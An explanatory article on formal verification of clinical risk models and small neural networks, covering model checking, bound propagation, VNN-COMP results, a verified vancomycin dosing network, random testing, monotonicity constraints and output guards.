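In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) checked a network that distinguishes two types of acute leukaemia, ALL and AML, by the activity of five genes. The network has 20 hidden units and two outputs, one for each type. They trained it on 38 patients, and it correctly classified 32 of 34 others.

The researchers tested how much measurement error those 32 labels could withstand. The model checker nuXmv independently raised or lowered each gene's value by up to a chosen percentage and searched for a combination that changed the label. Whenever it found one, the researchers reduced the percentage and ran it again. At 11%, no combination changed any of the 32 labels.

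This tolerance of ±11% applies only to inputs close to those of 32 patients, and only to errors that are whole percentages. A new patient could lie much closer to the boundary between the two types.

FANNet gave every combination of errors its own states. With n combinations and C possible labels, the search has:

states = 1 + n × C

With 23 possible errors for each of five genes, from −11% to +11%, there are 23⁵, or about 6.4 million, combinations, and the model has 12.9 million states. For this small network, a MATLAB script that tried every combination was faster than the model checker, but the script's time and memory use grew more quickly than the model checker's as the range of errors widened.

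In most of the counterexamples at larger errors, the network misclassified AML as ALL, probably because about 70% of the training patients had ALL. None of these counterexamples involved a raised value of the fifth gene, which suggested that such errors did not affect the network's classification. A later search with a faster tool found many more counterexamples, and a few of them did involve a raised fifth gene.

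### Fewer states and smaller ranges

*Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) presents that faster tool, FANNet+, which was built to overcome state-space growth. FANNet+ leaves the errors as unknowns in a formula and moves their limits into the rule being checked, which becomes "either the label is correct or an error exceeds its limit". All states with the same label then merge, leaving only 1 + C states, where C is the number of labels.

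The second test case was a network that predicts narrowed blood vessels from 13 patient attributes. It has hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 units and 622 parameters (weights and constants), compared with about 160 for the leukaemia network. Only the four attributes with continuous values received errors. If those are whole percentages too, the formulas give these counts:

| Network | Largest error | Combinations | States in FANNet | States in FANNet+ |
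|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | ±11% | 6.4 million | 12.9 million | 3 |
| Leukaemia | ±40% | 3.5 billion | 7.0 billion | 3 |
| Heart disease | ±2% | 625 | 1,251 | 3 |
| Heart disease | ±10% | 194,481 | 388,963 | 3 |

Some checks that had taken hours now took a few seconds, and the largest speedup was about 8,000-fold. Although the model has only three states, the solver inside nuXmv still has to process a formula that contains all the network's arithmetic, so the number of states no longer measures how much computation a check needs.

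The heart-disease network was fragile. Errors of up to 2% could change the labels of 5 of the 36 correctly classified patients, and errors of up to 10% could change 13. For a systolic pressure of 130 mmHg, a 2% error is less than 3 mmHg. The leukaemia network was much more robust, as errors of up to 40% could change only 8 of its 32 labels.

For rules that cover wide input ranges, the merged formula can become too large to solve, so FANNet+ also divides each input's range into a few segments. It lets one input vary over its whole range and fixes each of the others at a random value in one of its segments. It repeats this for every combination of segments and every choice of the varying input.

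Naseer and colleagues tried this on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 13,305 parameters, about 80 times as many as the leukaemia network. Checking one rule took 352 runs per network. Together those runs cover only 352 lines through a five-dimensional range, which have no volume. The method can therefore never prove that a rule holds, though any counterexample it finds is genuine. It found counterexamples to the rule checked here in 34 of the 45 networks, while the older solver Reluplex found them in 40.

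The claimed 80-fold gain in size therefore applies to finding faults. By 2025, three other tools could settle all 186 standard questions about the ACAS Xu networks, including those that require proofs, within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

### Exact cases and quick bounds

Those tools rely partly on exact case-splitting. Once a tool has fixed every ReLU unit as on or off, it can use linear programming to find the exact minimum of the output in that case. Reluplex works this way but postpones each on-or-off choice for as long as it can.

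The other idea is bound propagation, which pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. It is fast, but it may be too imprecise to settle the question. A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows both. Suppose the rule is that everyone aged 80 to 100 with a creatinine of 2 to 4 mg/dl is high risk. The network first rescales both inputs to run from 0 to 1:

```
a = (age - 80) / 20
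c = (creatinine - 2) / 2

z1 = 2a + c - 1        h1 = max(0, z1)
z2 =  a + c - 1        h2 = max(0, z2)

score = h1 - h2 + 0.5      high risk if score > 0.25
```

The simplest bounds take the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| z1 | −1 | 2 |
| h1 | 0 | 2 |
| z2 | −1 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 |
| score | 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5 |

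The score lies between −0.5 and 2.5, which doesn't settle whether it always exceeds 0.25. The lower bound is too low because it combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2. No patient has both, since h2 is highest for the oldest patients with the worst kidney function, and their h1 is high too.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of this connection by enclosing each unit between straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For z2 between −1 and 1, h2 is never above (z2 + 1)/2. For any z1, h1 is never below z1/2. Substituting these lines gives:

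```
score >= z1/2 - (z2 + 1)/2 + 0.5
       = (2a + c - 1)/2 - (a + c)/2 + 0.5
       = a/2
       >= 0
```

The lower bound has risen from −0.5 to 0, which is still below 0.25. So the tool splits the problem according to whether the second unit is on or off:

- **Off:** h2 is 0, so the score is h1 + 0.5, which is at least 0.5.
- **On:** h2 equals z2, and h1 is at least z1, so the score is at least z1 − z2 + 0.5 = a + 0.5, which is also at least 0.5.

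Both parts pass, so the rule holds for every patient in the range, including those with fractional values. The proof needed two cases instead of four because the first unit did not have to be split.

Alternating between bounds and splits is called branch and bound. The tool discards every part whose bounds settle the question and splits the rest again. For ReLU networks the process must end, since at worst it continues until every unit is fixed as active or inactive. However, the problem is NP-complete, and the number of parts can grow exponentially.

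A tool can also split the range of an input, but that would have been a worse choice here. Halving the age range gives simple lower bounds of 0 for the younger half and −0.5 for the older half, so neither half is settled.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how the leading tools refine this method. The example used a hand-picked slope of 1/2 for the line below h1. α,β-CROWN adjusts all such slopes automatically to get the best bound, carries the conditions from earlier splits into later bounds, and runs these calculations on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT also stores the cause of each contradiction, as SAT solvers do. PyRAT splits inputs when the network is small and ReLU units when it is large.

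### What the tools solved in 2025

The VNN-COMP competition has compared tools for verifying neural networks every year since 2020. In 2025, seven tools competed on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a rule, an input range and a time limit, and the tool had to prove that the network followed the rule for every input in the range or produce a counterexample.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main part of the competition, or 95%. The share varied with the type of network:

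| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small images, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| Small images, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| Small images, transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |

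The last row comes from a separate part of the competition. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were the hardest to verify for their size. Each had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of images correctly. All three sets of image questions were harder than average because their proposers had removed those that a basic bound calculation could prove.

The winner also solved all 18 questions about an image network with 138 million parameters, so size alone did not determine whether a question could be solved. Some of those questions allowed only a single pixel to change.

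Some of the reported proofs were wrong. In one set of 50 questions, each rule had a deliberately hidden counterexample, yet NeuralSAT reported that 12 of the rules held and CORA reported that 18 did. The winner found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had designed the set. On the images with 100 classes, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 questions, but 19 of these conflicted with counterexamples from other tools once the judges allowed for tiny rounding differences. One of NNV's methods gives only a probabilistic guarantee. A hospital should therefore check which method produced a "proved" verdict and confirm it with a second tool or a proof certificate.

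These figures are probably already out of date. VNN-COMP scheduled its next round for July 2026 in Lisbon.

### Why results near one patient don't cover the whole range

Most of the image questions are local. In the transformer questions, for example, each colour value can change by one step out of 255. A clinical rule often has to hold for all ages from 18 to 110 and every possible creatinine level, which is a very different problem even for the same network.

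Bounds get looser as the input range widens, because more units can be either on or off. For a 90-year-old with a creatinine of 2.2 in the small network above, letting the age vary by one year and the creatinine by 0.1 keeps z2 between −0.5 and −0.3. The second unit is therefore always off, and the simplest bounds prove a score of at least 0.5 without any split. Over the full range, both units can switch and the same bounds fail. In a network with hundreds of units, a local check may leave only a few undecided, while a global check may leave nearly all of them undecided.

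Local results are also hard to combine into a result for the whole input space. Suppose each check covers a tenth of the range of every numerical input and takes one second. The GRACE inputs have four numerical measurements and 32 combinations of the other inputs, so covering them all would take 320,000 checks, or just under four days. A model with eight numerical inputs and no others would need 100 million checks, which would take more than three years.

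Verifying a network over its whole input space works only for rules that can hold everywhere, such as an if-then rule or monotonicity. It does not work for the usual local rule, that a patient's label stays the same under small changes to the input. Proving the local rule for a thousand patients gives little evidence about whether the network always labels severe heart failure "high risk".

The competition included some questions that resemble global clinical checks. In one set, called cersyve, the tools had to determine whether a safety condition holds for every possible state of a controlled machine. The networks in this set have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Kaulen and colleagues report that the winner solved all 12 questions, the runner-up 10 and the third-placed tool 8. So a global check looks realistic for a small clinical network that takes a few measurements, but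 the choice of tool matters much more than in the easier local tasks.

### A dosing network that stays below the toxic level

The most complete medical example concerns treatment rather than risk prediction. Vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours and proved that the concentration in their model of the body never exceeds a set limit, however long the treatment lasts.

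The network takes the current concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units, and about 9,000 parameters. A verifier for neural networks can check one decision of this network, but it doesn't model how the drug behaves afterwards. Tools that model the drug and the network together from dose to dose accumulate errors in their bounds, so they can only cover a limited period.

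Sirman and colleagues avoided this by splitting the proof in two. They model the body as a single compartment that absorbs an oral dose and then eliminates it. The concentration that one dose adds after t hours is:

```
dose × ka / (V × (ka - ke)) × (exp(-ke × t) - exp(-ka × t))
```

Here ka is the rate of absorption, ke the rate of elimination and V the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke) and then falls. For a given patient, the height of the peak is simply proportional to the dose. With made-up values of 1 and 0.1 per hour and 50 litres, the peak comes after 2.6 hours, and every milligram of the dose adds 0.0155 mg/l to it. The rule for the network is then:

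current concentration + 0.0155 × dose ≤ limit

If the limit is 20 mg/l and the patient already has 8 mg/l, the network's output may be at most about 775 mg. The rule only adds an input to a multiple of the output and doesn't involve exponentials or time, so an ordinary solver can check it. The researchers used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to check the rule over the full stated range of all five inputs.

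The second half of the proof shows why this one-step rule is enough:

1. When the network chooses a dose, the concentration is at or below the limit.
2. From then on, all earlier doses contribute less and less, provided the time between doses is at least the time to the peak.
3. The new dose never adds more than its peak, and the rule leaves room for that.
4. So the concentration stays at or below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies again.

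Sirman and colleagues wrote this argument in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proof assumes, without a certificate, that the result from the solver, Marabou, is correct for the network, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

The guarantee holds only if ka, ke and V are right for the patient, and someone has to rerun the solver for each new set of values. If a patient's kidneys begin to fail, the drug leaves the blood more slowly and the values no longer fit. The formula also assumes an oral dose. It would need replacing for severe infections, for which hospitals normally give vancomycin into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it.

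The verified range is also narrow, requiring a white cell count of at least 7.5 thousand per microlitre and a temperature of at least 36.5 °C. A count of 5 thousand is normal, so a patient could leave the range by recovering. The total in the printed theorem includes only doses the system has given. Any drug already in the blood at the start affects the first dose but is then left out of the total, so the proof is safest to read as covering only patients who start with none.

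A network could stay below the toxic level without treating the infection, for example by always giving a dose of zero. The training data came from 50 simulated patients whose doses followed a fixed set of rules. Sirman and colleagues built the network to show that the proof method works, and did not evaluate how well it treats patients.

The same method could help with risk models that hospitals use repeatedly, by finding a rule about a single output that implies the desired result for the whole course of treatment.

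### Markov models with learned probabilities

Health economists often describe the course of a disease with a Markov model, in which patients move between conditions with fixed probabilities. In the sepsis model that Gross checked, those probabilities came from counts of events in hospital records. They can also come from a risk model, which gives each patient different probabilities.

Suppose a patient at home has a probability p of returning to hospital and otherwise recovers for good. A patient in hospital dies with probability q and otherwise goes home. A network calculates p and q from the patient's measurements. If H is the probability of eventually dying for a patient now at home, and W is the same for a patient in hospital, then:

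```
H = p × W
W = q + (1 - q) × H
```

Solving these gives H = pq / (1 − p(1 − q)). To prove that H stays below 7% for every patient, a verifier has to find the patient with the highest H.

If bound propagation shows that p is at most 0.3 and q at most 0.2, then H is at most 7.9%. This bound is inconclusive because p and q may never reach those maximums for the same patient. An exact method has to track how p and q both depend on the patient's measurements. It also has to solve equations in which unknowns are multiplied together, which linear programming cannot do.

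Maaz and Chan (2025), in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, turn this into a bilinear program, an optimisation problem that allows products of two variables. Their method covers linear models, trees and neural networks. It first computes bounds on the probabilities, then uses them to narrow the search, which made it up to 100 times faster than general-purpose solvers. It slows down as the networks get deeper, because each extra layer adds on/off choices to a problem that already contains products.

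Such a proof can cover results like the chance of dying or the expected time in hospital, which matter more to patients than a single label. It still assumes that the next step depends only on the current condition, but a real patient's third admission may be more dangerous than the first.

### Models that read sequences or text

A risk model can also take a sequence as input, such as 24 hours of vital signs. Current tools can answer some useful questions about such a model if the sequence has a fixed length and the network is fairly small. One VNN-COMP task has the same form, although it concerns aircraft. Its networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and predict how long a part will last from a window of sensor data. The questions cover robustness, monotonicity and if-then rules, and six of the seven tools solved all 62. In the robustness questions, however, only 2 to 16 of the 400 to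 800 inputs changed, starting from one recorded window.

Networks that take complete health records as input are much harder to verify. A record of 1,000 entries, each with one of 50,000 possible codes, can take about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ forms. An extra diagnosis also shifts the position of every later entry, so two clinically similar records may not be close by any measure a solver can use.

For text, researchers usually verify only the last part of the system. In the sentence-classification task in the table above, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is then reduced to 30 numbers. A small network with 128 hidden units then assigns the sentence to one of two classes. One of the two data sets consists of medical questions to a chatbot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and found the smallest box containing the resulting points. The tools then had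 to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same class.

The winner proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647, even though the designers had trained the networks to resist such changes. Neither result directly shows how the networks handle real sentences, because a new rewording may fall outside the box and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model, which performs most of the computation.

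No network in the competition had close to the billions of parameters of a large language model. There is also no usable rule to prove about such a model across all inputs. "Severe heart failure leads to high risk" is easy to state when Killip class is an input, but when the input is clinical notes, nobody can write a formula that picks out all the ones describing severe heart failure.

The exception is a language model that only ever receives a fixed form with a few blanks, because a program can fill in every combination and record the answers. On Martins's grid, the eight GRACE inputs give 5.7 million forms, which would take 32 hours to check at 50 forms a second. The check proves the rule for those forms if the model always gives the same answer to the same text, which requires switching off random sampling and controlling rounding. But a language model has no known cut-offs, so its answers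 for ages 70 and 80 don't prove that the rule holds at 75. Checking the finer grid of 46 billion patients would take 29 years at the same speed.

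## What to do when a global check does not finish

A global check sometimes runs out of time or memory before it finds a proof or a counterexample. The result is then "unknown", no matter how long the tool searched without finding a fault.

The yearly competition for neural-network verifiers penalises wrong answers but not unfinished checks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, a crash or "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 15 times out of 16. A hospital should be stricter still, because a false proof can make doctors trust a faulty model.

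### Reporting the part that finished

Most model checkers report nothing useful when they run out of time, even if they have covered much of the range. Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011), in *Conditional Model Checking*, propose that the tool instead return a condition under which it has proved the rule. For a risk model, the condition could be "age below 80", and a second tool would then have to check only patients aged 80 and over. In one of their examples, the first tool can prove the half of a program that contains a long loop and the second can prove the half that contains a multiplication, but neither can prove both.

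The finer GRACE grid, split into 2,592 runs by age, Killip class and the yes/no inputs, shows how this could work. Suppose the runs for ages 20 to 79 finish and the others do not. The report could then read:

```
Rule      a higher creatinine never lowers the risk
Proved    ages 20 to 79, other inputs over their full range
Unknown   ages 80 to 100 (time limit reached)
Broken    no counterexample found
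```

A percentage would be less informative. In this example, 74% of the runs finished. If ages follow a bell curve with the average and spread of the Coimbra data, those runs cover about 94% of patients, but the other 6% are among those at highest risk. *Model Checker Execution Reports* (2016) warns of a similar problem with ordinary software, where a large explored structure may correspond to very few real executions of the program.

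It is best to split the range into separate runs before starting, because if a single large search runs out of memory, it can be hard to tell which combinations it had finished. The runs for the most important patients should come first.

For the patients who remain, developers can use several other methods, which guarantee different things:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
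| Local check at run time | Small changes in this patient's measurements don't change the label | Whether the label is right |
| Random tests | With 95% confidence, few inputs break the rule | Which inputs break it |
| Model built to obey the rule | The rule holds for every input | Other rules, and possibly some accuracy |
| Guard that overrides outputs | The final label obeys the rule if the guard gets correct data | Every fault the rule doesn't mention |

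### Checking each patient at run time

Martins and colleagues tested local checks on the 460 patients from Santa Cruz Hospital. The GRACE program labelled each patient. Spin then tried every combination of changes to the patient's age (up to 4 years in either direction), heart rate (up to 5 beats per minute), systolic pressure (up to 3 mmHg) and creatinine (up to 0.1 mg/dl). If all these neighbours had the same label as the patient, the software marked the label as "confident". The researchers did not vary the Killip class or the yes/no inputs, because they considered patients who differ in those too dissimilar to count as neighbours.

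Each check took an average of 61,036 states, 131.5 MB of memory and 0.03 seconds, and none took longer than 0.05 seconds. The label was stable for 384 patients and could change for the other 76:

| | All patients | Stable label | Label could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 460 | 384 | 76 |
| Accuracy | 55.2% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| Sensitivity | 79.4% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Specificity | 53.3% | 55.2% | 44.6% |

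The 100% sensitivity in the last column is based on only two patients. The specificity in that group is 0.4459 to four decimal places, and 33/74 is the only fraction with a denominator of 76 or less that rounds to this number. So 74 of the 76 patients had no event and two did. GRACE labelled both of them high risk, but with two events, a 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is 16% to 100%.

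The same calculation gives the numbers for both groups:

| | Stable label, event | Stable label, no event | Could change, event | Could change, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 25 | 158 | 2 | 41 |
| Labelled low risk | 6 | 195 | 0 | 33 |

These numbers add up to 33 events, one fewer than the rates for all patients imply, so the researchers must have counted one low-risk patient differently in the two calculations.

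A stable label is often wrong. Of the 205 wrong labels in the table, 164 were stable, including those of all six patients who had an event after GRACE labelled them low risk. A patient whose score is far below the threshold keeps the label "low risk" under any small change, but can still have a heart attack for reasons GRACE doesn't measure. "Stable under small changes" would therefore be a better message for doctors than "confident".

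The warnings were not very precise either, since 35 of the 76 patients who got one had the right label. Labels that could change were wrong more often than stable ones, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the groups did not differ. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for cameras that help aircraft land, where false alarms often offset much of the safety gain.

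The ranges partly determine how many patients get a warning. Martins kept each range below half the width of the score's bands and wanted more than 75% of patients to count as confident. Measurement error would be a better basis for setting the ranges. A blood pressure reading can easily be off by more than 3 mmHg, while a hospital usually knows a patient's age exactly.

Martins also tried using a second model for patients whose label could change, and averaged the results over 50 random test groups. With PURSUIT as the second model, specificity rose from 53% to 55% and sensitivity stayed at 79%. Wider ranges, such as 6 years for age and 9 mmHg for blood pressure, sent about a quarter of patients to PURSUIT and raised specificity to 56%. With the wider ranges and a decision tree trained on the hospital's data as the second model, specificity rose to 62% but sensitivity fell to 68%.

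### Why local checks stay cheap

The cost of a local check depends on the width of the ranges around the patient:

9 ages × 11 heart rates × 7 pressures × 3 creatinine values = 2,079 neighbours

The full age range doesn't appear in this product, so extending it from 100 to 110 years would not slow the check. The wider ranges Martins tried give 13 × 17 × 19 × 7 = 29,393 neighbours, about 14 times as many.

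Martins concludes that feasibility depends on the width of the search, not the model's complexity. This is true only if the number of varied inputs stays small. With eight numerical inputs and nine values for each, a patient has 43 million neighbours, and Spin would need more than a billion states. Each neighbour also takes longer to score with a larger model. With an ensemble of 1,000 trees, scoring the 2,079 neighbours would take about seven seconds at the speed of the global GRACE search. A tool such as VoTE, which works with boxes, is a better choice for an ensemble that large.

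Grese and Pasareanu describe a less demanding local check that rules out only one particular wrong label. For a score with three risk levels, a hospital could check that no close neighbour of a high-risk patient is labelled "low" and ignore changes to "intermediate". This would reduce the number of warnings.

### Random tests and the rule of three

Random testing can limit how common violations are, even when a proof is out of reach. Suppose a share p of all inputs breaks the rule. A randomly chosen input obeys it with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

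```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05) = -3.0 (rounded)
p = 3/n (approximately, because ln(1 - p) is close to -p when p is small)
```

If n randomly chosen inputs all pass a check, the "rule of three" gives 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of all inputs would fail it. Martins compared the Python and Promela versions of GRACE on 460 patients and found no difference. If those patients were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that the two versions disagree on at most about 0.65% of similar patients.

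A million passed tests reduce the limit to three in a million. Up to 17 of the 5.7 million patients on the original GRACE grid could still break the rule, as could up to about 138,000 of the 46 billion on the finer grid.

The chance that a million tests will find a fault depends on the model. The banded GRACE table has 65,856 combinations of bands, so a million tests spread evenly over them would almost certainly find a fault in any one combination. A tree ensemble with 50 thresholds per measurement can have 216 million groups, and a million tests spread evenly over those would have about a 0.5% chance of finding a fault that affects only one group.

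The limit applies only to the kind of inputs the tests sample. Tests spread evenly over the input range show what share of the range breaks the rule, but real patients may cluster in the faulty part. Tests on hospital records describe the hospital's current patients, but the number of records is limited. For an if-then rule, every test should use a patient who meets the condition, since the others pass automatically.

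Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that demonstrating the very low failure rates such software needs would take an impractical amount of testing. Computing time is less of an obstacle for a risk model. To show with 95% confidence that at most one input in a billion breaks a rule, a developer needs to run three billion tests without a failure. At the speed of Kumar's grid check for the earthquake model, this would take less than six minutes. But no hospital has three billion patient records to test on, so the developer would have to generate artificial patients and justify the distribution they are drawn from.

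If a test fails, the model has broken the rule, and the developer has to repair the model. The count then restarts from zero with new random inputs.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with proof. The method uses random samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and regression trees to divide the input space along it. It then identifies regions that are entirely safe or unsafe, and refines the most probable undecided regions first. For example, if the safe regions contain 98% of patients and the unsafe ones 0.5%, the probability that a patient's output obeys the rule is between 98% and 99.5%. This range does not have the rule of three's 5% chance of error, but it still depends on the assumed distribution of patients.

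### Models built to obey the rule

Developers can also train a model that cannot break the rule. Monotonicity is the easiest rule to build in, because the main gradient-boosting programs offer it as a setting. The user states the direction for each input, for example that a higher creatinine must never lower the risk. XGBoost then restricts which splits a tree may use and limits the values in its leaves (Koklev, 2025, *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*). When a tree splits on creatinine, the branch with higher values must get an output at least as high as the other branch's. The limits on leaf values ensure that splits further down can't reverse this order. Because every tree obeys the rule, their sum does too.

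A ReLU network's output cannot fall as creatinine rises if every weight on a path from creatinine to the output is zero or positive, because ReLU never turns an increase into a decrease. But this constraint also prevents the output from rising steeply and then levelling off, because its slope can only stay constant or increase as creatinine rises. Designers therefore often replace ReLU with a function that flattens out.

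Full monotonicity also makes if-then rules easy to check. Suppose the developers have constrained the model so that predicted risk can only rise or only fall as each input increases, and the rule is that patients aged 90 or over in Killip class III or IV are high risk. The patient with the lowest predicted risk in this group is 90 years old, in class III, and has the safest possible value of every other input. If the model labels this patient high risk, the rule holds for the whole group, however many trees the model has. Inputs such as temperature, which are dangerous when too high or too low, need a separate search.

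The loss of accuracy from constraining a model varies widely. Koklev compared constrained and unconstrained models on five credit data sets with three boosting programs. The constraints lowered the c-statistic by between almost nothing and 2.9% of its value. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large data sets and largest on smaller ones with many constrained inputs.

Abbas and colleagues trained their bladder cancer model on only 435 patients, but constraining it did not reduce its performance. Eleven of its 18 inputs had no constraint, and these made up for the reduced influence of tumour stage and carcinoma in situ. A constrained model with only five inputs did as well as the one with all 18, with a c-statistic of 0.727 against 0.723, but with three inputs the c-statistic dropped to 0.682.

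Kumar's constraints reduced accuracy much more on the earthquake data. Constraining three of the four inputs lowered the XGBoost model's accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%, because only one input was left unconstrained. None of the 33 models in the study both exceeded 80% accuracy and obeyed all four rules.

The constrained XGBoost model still broke three of the rules because a monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of change in risk but not its level. The model can respond correctly to deeper groundwater and still predict spreading at a depth of 5.01 m. Kumar then constrained all four inputs of the additive model. This model satisfied every rule except the one on groundwater, where the solver found a site with a predicted risk of 50.3%, just above the 50% limit. Its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 67.2%. Developers therefore need to check the other rules again after adding constraints.

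Another option is a simpler score, though simple models can also learn the wrong direction for a risk factor. Abbas and colleagues trained a logistic regression 50 times on different parts of the bladder cancer data, and each time it gave carcinoma in situ a weight that lowered the risk. In a logistic regression, at least, anyone can see this fault from the sign of the weight. A simple model can also be too inaccurate to use. The decision tree that Martins trained on the hospital data would be easy to verify, but on its own it detected only 21% of events, compared with 79% for GRACE.

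### A guard that overrides forbidden outputs

Martins lists three responses to a broken rule: train the model again, relax the rule, or make sure that the application overrides the bad decisions. The third needs only a few lines of code after the model:

```
label = model(patient)
if age >= 90 and killip >= 3:
    label = "high risk"
```

The final label now satisfies the rule whatever the model outputs. A person can verify this by reading the code, so the guard works even for a model too large for any solver. It also keeps working after the developers retrain the model.

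A guard can enforce monotonicity too, by replacing the model's risk f with:

g(x) = the highest value of f for this patient at any creatinine up to the measured one

A patient with a higher creatinine gets the maximum of a longer list of predictions, so the reported risk can't fall as creatinine rises. If the software records creatinine in tenths up to 20 mg/dl, this takes at most 200 runs of the model per patient. For the pneumonia model, the guard would give each asthmatic patient the higher of the two risks predicted with and without asthma. An asthmatic patient would never rank below an otherwise identical patient without asthma, although the asthmatic patient's true risk could be higher than the guard reports. Enforcing the rule for several inputs at once means searching all their combinations, which multiplies the number of runs.

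*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes a general way to enforce rules about the order of a network's outputs. An extra layer leaves the outputs unchanged if they already obey the rules. Otherwise it rearranges them, keeping the network's first choice whenever the rules allow it.

### New faults that a guard can introduce

Even the two simple lines above can fail, because they depend on the hospital's data. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* describes a program that reminded doctors to measure blood pressure if the record contained no recent reading. The program recognised only the code for "systolic blood pressure", but the clinics stored their readings under a separate code for "systolic blood pressure, sitting", so it missed readings that were in the record. A guard with the same fault would never detect a dangerously low pressure.

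Such faults are common, according to *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories*, often because someone changes a code or another part of the records system. People notice a rule that fires too often because it annoys them, but one that has stopped firing can go undetected for a long time. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine faulty rules from several healthcare organisations, including some that fired wrongly and some that failed to fire. A simple precaution is to send an artificial patient who meets the guard's condition through the whole system every day and check that the label changes.

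A guard can also become outdated while its code stays the same. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at Mayo Clinic. In April 2023, staff dismissals of an alert about isolating infectious patients jumped. The researchers found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it, but the clinic had ended universal masking around that time. Staff dismissed the most frequent alerts about 95% of the time, so a guard that only displays a warning may have little effect. Changing the label is more reliable, but the screen should say that a rule, not the model, produced the new label.

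Guards can also conflict with the model or with each other. Suppose a guard labels everyone in Killip class III high risk but leaves class IV to the model. If the model labels a class IV patient low risk, the guard creates a new monotonicity violation. This can't happen if the model is monotone and the guard's condition stays true as a patient gets sicker, as "class III or IV" does. Two guards conflict if one requires "low risk" for patients under 50 and another requires "high risk" after a cardiac arrest, because a 45-year-old who has had a cardiac arrest meets both conditions. A solver can search for such overlaps quickly because it needs only the guards' conditions, not the model.

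A guard does not fix the fault in the model. A model that labels a 90-year-old in class III low risk probably makes the same mistake for an 89-year-old, whom the guard does not cover. The software should therefore record each override, and the developers should retrain the model if there are many.

### Choosing what to do

1. Make the check smaller by testing one value per band, splitting the range or using a solver suited to the model. Run it again with a fixed time limit.
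2. If it still doesn't finish, record the ranges in which the rule is proved and mark the rest "unknown". If there is a counterexample, repair the model or correct the rule first.
3. For an if-then rule, add a guard. Test it through the whole records system and check that it doesn't conflict with other rules.
4. For a monotonicity rule, retrain the model with the constraint and compare its sensitivity and specificity on patients it has not seen. If it loses too much, try a guard that takes the maximum, or a simpler score.
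5. For other rules, run random tests on the unknown part. Report the number of tests, how the inputs were chosen and the limit of 3/n.
6. Add a local check at run time if small measurement errors could change the label and doctors have a useful response, such as repeating the measurement.
7. If a violation could seriously harm a patient and neither a guard nor a constraint prevents it, don't let the software score patients in the unknown part. Show "outside verified range" and leave the assessment to the doctor.
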